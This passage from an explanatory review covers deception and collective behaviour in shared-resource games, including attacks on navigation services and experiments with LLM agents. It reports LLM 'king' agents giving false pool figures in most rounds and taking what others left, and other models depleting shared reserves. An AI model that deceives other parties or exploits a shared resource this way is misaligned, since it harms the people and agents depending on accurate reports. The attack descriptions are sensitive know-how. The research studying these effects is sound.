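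Pan and Zhu tested this on a model of the road network in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, during a month-long evacuation of 34,200 people a day. The simulated attacker saw only the total delay after each attack and used it to improve the next one. After 15 days, the total delay was more than four times the lowest possible, and it later settled at about 3.6 times. Much of the traffic had ended up on four of the network's 76 road links.

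These figures assume that drivers keep trusting the service while sitting in traffic it does not report. Drivers who are not deceived could also offset the attack, as informed users of the two servers did when others wrongly believed one was down.

### Fake trips and fake accidents

An attacker may be able to mislead a navigation service without breaking into it. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Cyber Resilience Against Deceptive Information Attacks* (Yang and Zhu, 2024) describes how the artist Simon Weckert pulled a wagon with 99 smartphones along a street in Berlin. Google Maps treated the phones as slow-moving cars and showed a traffic jam that did not exist.

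Attackers can also request directions for trips that nobody will make. The service then spreads its real users across the roads as if the fake trips were real. *PRADA* (2024) analyses such attacks as a set of nested games. Real users choose their own routes, so the service has to recommend routes they will want to follow. The attacker moves first by submitting false demand, and the service responds. An evaluator then compares the damage from different types of attack.

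In Yang and Zhu's version, the attacker wants a certain number of real drivers to use a particular road, for example to bring customers to a business there, and looks for the smallest number of fake requests that will achieve this. They measure the impact on each road as

|traffic under attack − normal traffic| / normal traffic,

and average this over all roads to get the impact on the network. In their simulations, an attack on a single road also changed traffic elsewhere. An attacker who optimised the fake requests posed a greater risk than one who added or removed requests uniformly or at random. But this measure counts any change in traffic as an impact, including changes that help drivers.

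Yang and Zhu give an example of such a change, using the same journey times as the shortcut network above. The attacker invents heavy demand for the shortcut, so the service stops recommending it. The 30 real drivers split evenly between the two outer routes, and their total travel time falls from 120 to 105. Yang and Zhu call this the "Fragile Paradox" and stress that they constructed the example carefully to produce this effect.

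False accident reports can reach drivers directly. Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, showed 3,301 people a text message that warned of an accident and asked them to use other roads. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89% rated their likelihood of following the advice at 6 or more, and 55% did the same for forwarding the message to friends.

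In a simulated day of traffic in Chicago, false warnings covered ten road segments, counting each direction separately. When 25% of drivers followed the warnings, about 1,100 rides took at least an hour longer than usual. When 75% did, about 29,300 rides were delayed that much, roughly 27 times as many.

Many drivers gained from the attack. At 50% compliance, 9.3% of drivers had a longer journey and 7.3% had a shorter one. When the attacker chose the ten segments at random, the shares were almost equal, at about 5.5% each. Waniek and colleagues also prove that finding the most damaging set of targets is computationally intractable in general, so attackers must rely on rules of thumb. The simulated attack used a simple one, repeatedly picking the segment that lies on the largest number of shortest paths.

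The survey measured what people said they would do, and following a warning takes no effort in a questionnaire. The simulation may also exaggerate the damage, because its drivers keep to their original routes if they ignore the warning. Many real drivers would notice that the supposedly blocked roads were empty and move to them, which would ease congestion on the other roads. The attack also lasts a full day, long enough for a navigation service to discover that there had been no accident.

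### Steering people without lying to them

A planner can mislead people without making a false statement. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies people who decide one after another whether to buy a product that may be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal about its quality and sees what earlier people chose. The planner can influence them only by paying to make each signal more or less accurate. It cannot see the product's quality or falsify the signals, and everyone knows how accurate the signals are.

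Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that a car is good, and their private signals are right 75% of the time. Someone who gets a bad signal lowers this estimate to 44% and does not buy. If a planner reduces the signals' accuracy to 69%, a bad signal lowers the estimate only to 51%, so everyone buys regardless of their signal. Later buyers then can learn nothing from these purchases, and everyone may go on buying even if the car is bad.

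Arghal and colleagues work out the best policy for two kinds of planner. An altruistic planner, who wants people to make the right choice, spends resources on accurate signals when opinion is uncertain and stops when it is strong. In between, the altruist provides just enough accuracy that each person's choice reveals their signal to people who choose later. A biased planner, who wants everyone to buy, may spend more on accuracy when opinion is unfavourable, in the hope that an unexpected good signal will reverse it. Once opinion is moderately favourable, the biased planner makes the signals less accurate, as in the example.

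In simulations, language models played the planner and the buyers, and another model wrote personalised messages about the car. The model buyers reacted too little to messages that agreed with their existing beliefs and too much to messages that contradicted them. The model planner's choices were nonetheless within 10% of the theoretical optimum for most levels of public opinion. When the car was bad, biased planners reduced the buyers' welfare by 40–50% compared with no intervention, in both the theoretical calculations and the simulations.

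The simulations had no human participants, and the buyers did not share a scarce resource, since one person's purchase did not make the car worse for others. If they were choosing a server or a fishing ground, they would learn from the crowding that too many had made the same choice, and some would go elsewhere. The model is therefore better evidence of how a planner can shape beliefs than of how much those beliefs would change the use of a commons.

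### Which false beliefs last?

People usually stop believing a false report about a road once they drive on it, but Macault, Scarsini and Tomala (2020) show in *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games* that errors about unused roads can persist. In their model, each generation of drivers sees the traffic and delays on every road that earlier generations used, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Drivers care only about their own journeys, so nobody tries an unused road for the benefit of later drivers.

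In the example with the main road and the side road, suppose the main road is permanently clear, but a false report says that a landslide has added 80 minutes to every journey there. Ten per cent of drivers would still use it, because the side road would be crowded. Their journey would take 5 minutes instead of the expected 85, so they would discover that the report was false. If the report instead says 100 minutes, everyone takes the side road, which then takes 90 minutes. Nobody learns that the main road is clear. If drivers knew, their journeys would take only 45 minutes.

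Changes in traffic can correct the error. If demand rose by 30% one day, the side road would take 105 minutes, so some drivers would try the main road and discover its true delay. Macault and colleagues prove that drivers eventually behave as if they knew the true delays if the network is series-parallel, delays rise without limit as roads fill up, and demand sometimes comes close to the network's capacity. If every level of demand is also possible, their beliefs become true as well. On networks that are not series-parallel, some combinations of delays prevent drivers from ever learning to choose as they would with full information.

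The believers in the common ecosystem are harder to correct than misinformed drivers because their false belief concerns their own influence. A driver who doubts a report can test it by risking one slow journey, and others can see the result. Testing the belief would seem far riskier to a believer and, as explained earlier, would prove little. False reports can still do a lot of harm before anyone corrects them, but an attacker has to keep inventing new ones, while a self-verifying belief lasts without further effort.

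### Detection and distrust

Operators can detect many false reports by comparing them with independent measurements. In the two-server attack, the service reports a delay of 0.4 on A when users wait 0.8. A few test requests would expose the fraud, even though the reported total load looks normal. Fake demand also leaves evidence, because the users who requested directions never appear on the road.

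Yang and Zhu propose a trust constraint that limits how far a service may change its recommendations at once. The constraint caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a user's new and previous recommendations at a level that depends on that user's trust in the service. If a user previously received each of two routes half the time, a cap of 0.1 would let the service raise one route's share to about 72%. The cap limits what an attacker can achieve in one step, but it also slows the service's response to real accidents.

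To catch the biased planner in the car example, an auditor would have to check whether the planner makes its messages less informative when opinion favours the outcome it wants. A more accurate sensor would not help, because every message is genuine. Disclosure alone does not solve the problem either, since the buyers in that model already know how accurate their signals are.

False reports also make honest ones less effective, because drivers who have been deceived may stop listening. For example, a driver who thinks the chance of an accident is 60%, slightly above the true 50%, would follow the planner's honest recommendation to take the main road. But if the driver suspects that the service reverses more than a quarter of its recommendations, the driver takes the side road instead. If everyone ignored the service, the average journey would go back up from 61 to 65 minutes.

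### Deceiving people for their own good

A planner in the shortcut network could falsely announce that the link from C to D was closed. If everyone believed it, all journeys would take 3.5 minutes instead of 4. A defender of this lie can argue that all drivers get the shorter journey they want and none is made worse off to benefit another. Drivers acting separately could not achieve these shorter journeys, because each would save time by taking the shortcut while the others avoided it.

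An opponent can reply that the planner should close the link openly, which would have the same effect. The lie denies drivers the chance to object and hides the planner's mistakes. If a flood blocked the road from C to B, drivers might need the shortcut but would not try it because they thought it was closed.

Deceiving players is easier to defend when an open alternative would come too late, for instance in the first hour of an evacuation. But people also depend most on accurate information in an emergency, and if they discover a lie, they may ignore the next warning.

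Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. The planner's recommendations about the main road pass this test because they work even when drivers know the rule. The lie about the shortcut fails because any driver who knew the truth could save about half a minute by using the link. But passing the test does not make a policy acceptable, since the biased planner in the car example operates openly and still harms people.

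Many lies that reduce average delays do not benefit everyone they deceive. An operator who slightly exaggerates the delay on server A shortens the average wait but leaves the users who move to B worse off, so it cannot claim to be deceiving them for their own good. Honest recommendations can also leave some people worse off, such as drivers sent to the main road after an accident. But those drivers know the rule and can expect a shorter journey on average by following it, because the planner sends different people each day.

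## AI agents drawing on a shared resource

AI agents that run at the same time often share scarce resources, such as processors, network bandwidth, API quotas or budgets for tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants that work for different users and call the same API. If too many call it heavily, the provider slows everyone down. The assistants cannot negotiate with one another, and they act too fast for their users to approve each call. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, pumps and ventilators share one wireless channel, so an overload can delay an alarm.

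These cases resemble different games from the earlier sections, depending on what heavy use does to later supply.

| Shared resource | After heavy use | Closest earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Processors or servers | Queues form, then clear | The two servers |
| Bandwidth, or API calls per minute | Some requests fail, and the next minute starts afresh | The El Farol bar |
| Monthly budget of tokens or money | Nothing is left until next month | The quota that members hoard |
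| A store that regrows from what is left, such as an energy reserve | Less is available in later rounds | The common ecosystem |

Restraint saves something for later only in the last two cases. Bandwidth that nobody uses this minute is wasted.

### Accounting errors and strategic failures

A group of agents can overspend without facing any dilemma. Suppose ten agents share a budget of $100. Each checks the balance, sees $100 and starts a $20 job before the other charges appear, so together they spend $200. This is an accounting error, because each agent would have stopped if it had known the true balance. The operator can fix it by making agents reserve money before they start a job. If the agents instead knew that the money was running out and hurried to spend it first, the failure would be strategic, and better accounts would make them hurry more.

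It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally took some of them down. The incentives were those of a commons, since each crawler's operator got the data while the harm fell on the websites and their visitors. But if the operators didn't know how much traffic they were causing, they may simply have made an engineering mistake.

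In experiments, researchers can check whether the agents understood the rules and look for failures that no test of a single agent would reveal. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) call it a "system-level alignment failure" when actions that are harmless one at a time add up, through a shared environment, to harm the agents could have avoided.

### GovSim and newer models

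GovSim was the first widely used test of language models in a commons, and its fishery was used in the Kant-Q experiment described earlier. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 simulated months. Each month the agents privately chose how much to take, then saw what the others had taken and discussed it. The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the others never did, and usually used up the resource within a month or two.

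Communication reduced overuse by 21%. Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents tended to preserve the resource for longer, with a correlation of 0.83, but this may only mean that more capable models do better at both. A Kantian prompt also made the resource last longer, mostly because of the numbers it contained.

Piatti and colleagues also tested how a greedy newcomer affects a group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a fifth joined, which was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing of what had happened before. With the newcomer, the resource survived in 33% of runs, compared with 53% without it, and the average gain fell by almost half. There were five runs in each of three settings, so the drop in survival amounts to only three runs. The newcomer was also far from negligible, since it made up a fifth of the group and could request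 everything in the lake.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a similar game with eleven models, most of them newer. Four agents running the same model shared a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to the original $120. When all four agents had equal powers, five of the six models in the main results preserved the pool in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two of five runs.

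The improvement since GovSim probably comes mainly from a difference between the games, since GPT-4o took part in both studies and went from 53% to 100%. Agents in Borah's game give up much less money by showing restraint. An agent that takes $3 from the pool earns $1, while $3 left in the pool earns each of the four agents $0.75. Leaving it therefore costs an agent only $0.25 in that round and gives the other three $2.25 between them. In GovSim, agents earn only from what they take.

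### An energy reserve under scarcity

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that newer models still run down a resource when it is scarce. In their experiment, four copies of one model each managed the electricity of one household. Each household produced some power by day and could draw on a shared reserve at night. The reserve regrew fastest when it was half full. The agents saw the reserve's level and expected inflow but not one another's past choices, and they did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone.

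The households' combined demand on the reserve was always 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round. Only the reserve's regrowth rate changed between conditions. The table shows how far below its fastest-regrowing level the reserve was, on average, over a run.

| Demand as a share of maximum regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
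| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

In the last condition, 29 of the 30 runs practically emptied the reserve. At the start, demand exceeded the maximum regrowth by only 1.8 kWh, a gap the households could have closed by each cutting their nightly use by less than 5%. Instead, they took almost their full demand in the first half of the run, and more than 93% of the shortfall that the public grid had to cover came in the second half.

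Selfishness alone does not explain why the models depleted the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish households following a fixed rule for how much to draw, save and contribute would have preserved the reserve if they discounted the future at about 5% per round. At 11%, they would have depleted it roughly as the models did. The models behaved as if they were impatient, but the experiment cannot show whether the cause was impatience, poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrew or a failure to coordinate. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help the other two models.

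### A king among peasants

A minority may matter because of what it believes or because it has more power than everyone else. Borah's other games show the effect of power alone. In one, three "peasants" each take up to $30, then a "king" sees what they took and may take everything left. In another version, the king is called a boss and can also take no more than $30.

Across the eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool survived was 35% lower with a boss than among equals, and 73% lower with a king. The more of the remaining pool the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed. The names had little effect, since the two models Borah tested behaved much as before when he replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels.

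Many kings also reduced their own earnings by taking too much. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game, while a king who also takes $15 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, and so earns $20 in every round, or $240 over 12 rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left and always destroyed the pool in the first round. The models could evidently do the arithmetic, since in separate tests all six almost always predicted the next pool correctly and chose a sustainable plan over taking everything at once at least 92% of the time.

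In a third version, the king also announces the pool's size before the peasants choose, and the peasants see only this announcement. Kings played by six models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models usually understated the size, which could make the peasants take less. The table shows how often agents took more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain.

| Model | Peasants who see the true pool | Peasants who see the king's figure | King who cannot lie | King who can lie |
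|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 29% | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| o3 | 68% | 57% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 17% | 63% | 82% |

With GPT-5 and Llama, the false reports about the stock seem to have convinced most players to hold back, but the pool collapsed even sooner because the king took what they left. In the common ecosystem, a few believers could keep the stock above zero because nobody else could take their share, but a single player who moves last and has no limit can take it.

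The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false belief, because being able to lie may also have changed how the kings reasoned. Human raters judged 90% of the GPT-4o king's reasoning to be considerate of the group when the king could not lie, and 50% when it could. Each percentage comes from ten samples. A cleaner test would have the experimenter choose the false figure and keep the king's options the same.

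### Guessing the crowd

When agents share bandwidth or other capacity that resets each round, they need to avoid all requesting it at once. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language models repeatedly choose whether to request a resource with one or two places. An agent scored a point if it requested a place when there was room or stayed away when there was an overload. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity, the group size and recent attendance, but they could not communicate.

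With four agents and two places, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare this with 31% for agents that toss a coin. But selfish agents would not toss a coin. If the other three do, an agent wins half the time by requesting a place and only an eighth of the time by staying away. If all four randomise in the same way and none can gain by changing, each requests a place about 65% of the time, because

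(1−q)²(1+2q) = q³

at q ≈ 0.65. The left side is the chance that at most one of the other three makes a request, and the right side is the chance that all three do. The resource is then overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what we would expect of selfish players, and the larger ones were worse. Mori and Johnson caution that other conditions also differed between the two groups, so model size may not be the cause.

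They also gave all three agents in a group the same personality, with one place to share.

| Instruction to all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Be cautious, and stay home when in doubt | 25% |
| Do the opposite of what most people will do | 70% |
| Believe that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Expect that the bar won't be too crowded | 89% |

If each agent had requested the place at random a third of the time, 26% of rounds would have been overloaded. The cautious agents did about as well, but their instruction describes a preference, whereas the optimists' describes a belief about the others. That belief was false in about nine rounds out of ten, and the optimists kept making requests even though they could see this from the attendance figures. A prompt can therefore keep an agent acting on a belief that any attentive player would have given up, so false beliefs may last longer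 in AI agents than the theory of self-verifying beliefs suggests. Mori and Johnson did not test a group of only pessimists, who expect everyone else to turn up.

Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents from all their runs into three types by behaviour. Their paper calls these types "tribes", though they are not groups that formed during play. Almost half of the agents requested a place about 85% of the time and rarely got one. A quarter made requests only 20% of the time, and their longest spell without success averaged 73.5 rounds. The rest made moderate use of the resource and did best. No type behaved like the random benchmark.

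#### Scarcity and abundance

Johnson studied the same problem with seven older language models of 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a cheap device. The models did not know the capacity or how many other models there were. Each round, a model read a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. A separate program added up the probabilities the model gave to all figures within capacity. A "follower" was more likely to request access when this sum was high, and an "anti-follower" when it was low. In some versions, agents could learn to follow more or less closely. In others, a program also sorted them into tribes with similar tendencies.

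When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, these groups caused more overloads than agents that made requests at random. When capacity was larger, the diverse groups that learned caused almost none. The change came at about the same ratio of capacity to agents with 11 agents as with 15. Tribes reduced overloads under scarcity because they limited how many agents moved together. With 15 agents, tribes cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the number of agents, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

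Johnson recommends identical cheap software when a resource is scarce. He models this software as agents that request the resource at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by population. But somebody had to know that ratio and program it in, and the other agents didn't have it. His result is a good argument for telling agents how scarce a resource is, and a weaker one against making them intelligent.

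He also reports that some agents scored well from the group's failure to share the resource. When the resource had room for only one of seven agents, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the followers in tribes won 84% of the time. They must have won mostly by staying away, since at least 75% of all rounds had to be overloads in which they did so. A device on the ward would win the same way by correctly predicting a busy channel and sending nothing.

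### When agents see only the total

Players in a large population usually observe only the aggregate, not each player's actions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that this can prevent cooperation. They tested Gemini Pro agents in the Cournot market described earlier and in the Kelly mechanism, which divides network capacity. Each agent in the Kelly mechanism pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of all bids. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, they both bid 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium and gain 0.5 after paying. If they both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but gains 0.9.

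Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. They learned to bid less once the prompt explained that lower bids would help everyone and suggested how to signal cooperation and punish a high bidder, which was close to giving them the strategy. In the Cournot market, two agents also moved from the Nash output of 5 each to the more profitable 3.75, but one went back to producing more as the last round approached.

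Groups of more than two agents also cooperated, provided they could see what each of the others did. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its best reply. The agents apparently needed to know who was cooperating in order to cooperate themselves.

Yao and colleagues looked for the agents' beliefs in their written reasoning. The agents tended to assume that the others had the same payoffs as they did, and gave less weight to the others' welfare when this assumption failed or when they did not know how many others there were. The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not give the real reason for a model's choice. Yao and colleagues also fitted weights for concern and fairness to the agents' actions round by round, but two adjustable weights can match almost any single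 action.

### Hundreds of agents

These experiments may be too small to show anything about very many players. With four agents, each makes up a quarter of the group, so an agent is right to believe that its own choices matter. Most runs also last no more than a few dozen rounds, and an agent may treat a short game differently from a resource it will need for years.

Willis and colleagues tested groups of up to 256 agents. To avoid asking a model for every move, they had it write a strategy once, first in words and then as a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for one that served the agent itself. The programs then played for 20 rounds, receiving only the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round and, in one game, the size of a shared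 stock.

In the game with a stock, each of n agents takes either 1/(2n) or 1/n of it, and the rest regrows. If a share c of the agents are restrained, the stock in the next round is

(c/2) · S · (3 − cS/K),

where S is the current stock and K its maximum. With 90% restrained, the stock settles at about 86% of its maximum. With 70% it settles at 20%, and with two-thirds or fewer it dwindles towards zero. A restrained tenth leaves about 15% of the stock each round, so as in the common ecosystem, a small minority can stop it from running out completely but cannot preserve much of it.

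An agent benefits less from its own restraint in a larger group. Switching to restraint saves an eighth of the stock before it regrows in a group of four, but only 1/512 in a group of 256, where the agent also shares the benefit with 255 others.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a user whose agent earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best.

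| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster if enough agents help | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Sharing a stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish agents took over in the larger groups, where group-minded agents were unlikely to play mostly with each other. Even without selfish strategies, Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only about 50% of the possible welfare in groups of 64 that shared a stock.

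These results answer the objection about numbers and are consistent with the theory that individual restraint becomes harder to sustain as each player's influence shrinks. They are less informative about long runs, because the 2,000 rounds describe how users choose their agents, while each game lasted only 20 rounds. Also, no agent could rewrite its program after seeing how the others played.

### What the agents believed

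| Study | The resource | The other agents | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Knew its size and how it regrew | Saw their choices and talked to them | Communication, moral reasoning, one agent's goal |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Saw its level and expected inflow | Did not see their past choices | Rate of regrowth |
| Borah | Saw its size, or the king's claim about it | Saw a history of earlier rounds | One agent's power, and who reported the size |
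| Mori and Johnson | Knew the capacity | Some had instructions about what to expect | Expectations, preferences and models |
| Johnson | Did not know the capacity | Predicted total demand | Capacity, diversity, learning and tribes |
| Yao and colleagues | Knew the formula for their own payoff | Assumed they had similar payoffs | Advice, and whether individual actions were visible |
| Willis and colleagues | Knew the rules and any stock | Saw how many had cooperated | Attitude, and the size and mix of the group |

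Only Mori and Johnson directly told agents what to expect of others, and only Borah's lying kings gave agents false figures for the stock. None of the experiments varied what agents believed about their own influence, which is the belief that protects the common ecosystem. To test the effect of that belief, researchers could tell a tenth of the agents that the stock may collapse if they personally take more than a certain amount. They would also need to give a second group the same limit without a reason, to tell whether the belief or the limit itself changed the agents' behaviour.

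### Copies of one model

In the continuum model, individual differences cancel out, so the aggregate is predictable even if each player's choice is not. Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of N agents requests a resource with probability q, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is c. The variance of the share that makes a request is

q(1−q) · [c + (1−c)/N].

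As N grows, the second term in the brackets vanishes but the first does not. Suppose 1,000 agents each make a request half the time, and the resource has room for 550 requests. If the agents choose independently, overloads occur in fewer than one round in a thousand. If their choices have a correlation of 0.1, overloads occur in more than a third of rounds, and adding more agents and capacity in proportion hardly lowers that rate.

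Agents can also share a bias without synchronising their choices. In the group of three optimists, the typical correlation between two agents' choices from round to round was only about 0.06. Overloads occurred because all three made requests too often. Three independent agents that each made a request in 80% of rounds would cause an overload in 90% of rounds, about the same rate as the optimists. Mori and Johnson suggest instead that similar reasoning causes overloads by synchronising agents.

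The two problems need different remedies. Random delays can stop agents from acting at the same time, but they do not correct a shared bias. Even if a program reversed 15% of decisions at random, three agents that always chose to take the one available place would still overload it 94% of the time. A better design would let the models decide how urgent their work is and have a separate program limit how often they make requests.

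Using different models in a group may help too. In Johnson's calculations, identical agents that learned did worst under scarcity because all seven could end up moving together. The experiments with larger models, by Borah and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, used copies of one model in each group and did not compare them with mixed groups.

Copies also make it less clear who the player is. Suppose 30% of the agents in the common ecosystem follow the same prompt, and everyone is taking the maximum. A single copy has a negligible effect on the stock, but if the operator edits the prompt so that all the copies take only 5% of the stock, 30% of the stock survives instead of none. The operator could also truthfully tell the copies that they will probably all decide alike, which gives evidential reasoners a motive for restraint without the false belief that the original believers needed.

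The same concentration makes mistakes more dangerous. In the two-server example, the false belief that server B was down had no effect on delays until more than 60% of users held it, because informed users offset its effect. An update to a model that runs 70% of the agents could give all of them such a belief at once, whereas people might acquire it one at a time. Testing the update on a few agents first might not reveal the problem, because the other agents would offset its effect on delays.

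## How a minority shifts a population of AI agents

When an operator changes a few agents, the others may copy the change instead of offsetting it. A trial on a small group could then alter the whole population. Researchers have studied this mainly with conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, where people care more about choosing the same option than about which option it is. They ask how large a committed minority has to be before everyone else adopts its choice.

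### The convention game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a matching game in groups of 24 or 48. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two letters without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few encounters, usually five. The prompt does not mention a wider population, yet the whole group settles on one letter.

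Once everyone used the same letter, the researchers added committed agents that always gave the other one. If a share x of an agent's partners use the new letter, the agent can expect 150x − 50 points from using it and 100 − 150x from keeping the old one. Switching therefore gives it more points only if more than half of its partners use the new letter.

A minority can still win because each agent sees only a few partners. Suppose agents use whichever letter most of their last five partners used, and 20% of the population is committed to the new one. About 6% of the other agents will by chance have met at least three committed agents in their last five encounters, so they switch. The new letter's share rises to 25%, more agents see a majority for it, and eventually everyone uses it. In a large population that follows this rule, the critical mass is 16.5%.

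The language models varied far more than this simple rule suggests. The smallest group that succeeded ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 70B to 67%, a majority, with Llama 2 70B. By comparison, Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% from a 2018 experiment with people and a range of 10% to 40% from theoretical models. For three of their four language models, they counted only changes within 30 rounds, so smaller groups might have succeeded with more time.

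Much of the variation arose because each model's groups tended to prefer one letter, and replacing that letter took a larger committed minority. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the less popular letter even with no committed agents.

A test of a single agent could miss this preference. With no history, Llama 3.1 70B chose almost evenly between Q and M. But after two mismatches in a row, one with each letter, it picked M 55% or 85% of the time, depending on which letter it had tried first. Small differences like this add up over many encounters, so the group usually settles on M.

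### Calculating a critical mass from a response curve

Predicting a critical mass requires knowing how an agent's choice depends on what others choose. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as support for renewable energy or fossil fuels. One agent at a time saw a list of what all the others supported, then stated its own choice. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing with the others.

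Almost all the responses fitted the same S-shaped curve. If a share q of the population supports an option, an agent picks it with probability

P(q) = ½·(1 + tanh[β(2q − 1 + h)]),

where tanh is a standard function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β (beta) measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference for the option.

If β = 2 and h = 0, an agent that sees 60% support for an option picks it 69% of the time, and one that sees 80% support picks it 92% of the time. These values of β and h are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of a particular model.

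Now suppose a share c of the population is committed to an option that hardly anyone else supports. In a large population, total support settles where

q = c + (1 − c)·P(q).

| Committed agents | Others who support their option | Total support |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 6% | 15% |
| 15% | 12% | 25% |
| 16% | 98% | 98% |

The critical mass is 15.9%. Below it, the equation has two stable solutions, one with low support and one with high support, and an unstable solution between them. A population that starts near the low solution stays there. Above 15.9%, only the high solution remains. If the committed agents then leave, support stays at 98%, because high support is also a solution when c = 0.

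β is the slope of this curve where opinions are evenly split, and it works like the slope in the multiplier. When β is below 1, committed agents can shift the average, but there is no critical mass. Stronger conformity makes an established majority harder to overturn, so increasing β from 2 to 3 raises the critical mass from 16% to 24%.

The model's own preference matters even more. Suppose agents that see an even split pick their favourite 69% of the time, which corresponds to a preference of h = 0.2. The critical mass is then 4% for a group that promotes the favourite, but 28% for a group that opposes it. When h is above about 0.27, the population moves to its favourite even without committed agents. This could explain why some letters were much easier to replace than others.

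In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, the observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones on average. On one question, adding 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones permanently changed the majority opinion. On another, the ordinary agents returned to their earlier opinion as soon as the 225 committed agents left.

A majority could persist against the model's own preference in about 60% of the opinion pairs for both Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and in about 30% for GPT-5 mini. These models are fairly small, and De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable ones follow the majority more closely. On the curve above, more capable models would be harder for a minority to shift, but more likely to stay with a majority opinion they would not have chosen themselves.

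### Different conventions and larger populations

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for every pair of words in sets of alternatives, using four openly available models. In populations of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a second pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. For a third, the whole population switched in one direction on its own, and no committed group was large enough to bring it back. An operator who knows that a convention resists one alternative therefore knows little about how well it resists another.

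The critical mass also depends on population size. In small groups, it can vary considerably from run to run because chance encounters have a large effect. As the population grows, the critical mass may rise or fall, depending on the model and the words, before it levels off. Flint and colleagues calculate this final value with a mean-field model, and simulations of individual agents match it.

Their calculation works like the one above but also tracks what agents remember. With two words and a memory of three encounters, there are 64 possible full memories. The researchers measure how often the language model picks each word given each memory, then calculate where the shares of agents with each memory settle.

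Flint, Aiello, Pastor-Satorras and Baronchelli found in 2025 that a group's size affects which conventions it prefers, in ways that differ between models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Llama 3.1 70B agents choosing between "young" and "old" could agree on one word in small groups, but never did above a certain size. A threshold measured with 24 agents may therefore be a poor guide to a population of thousands.

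A committed group can sometimes bring about a difficult change more easily by first establishing an intermediate convention, but Flint and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of two-step routes took less total commitment than the direct change. Making a third word available can also raise or lower the critical mass, even if nobody promotes it.

### Forecasting a shift from ordinary logs

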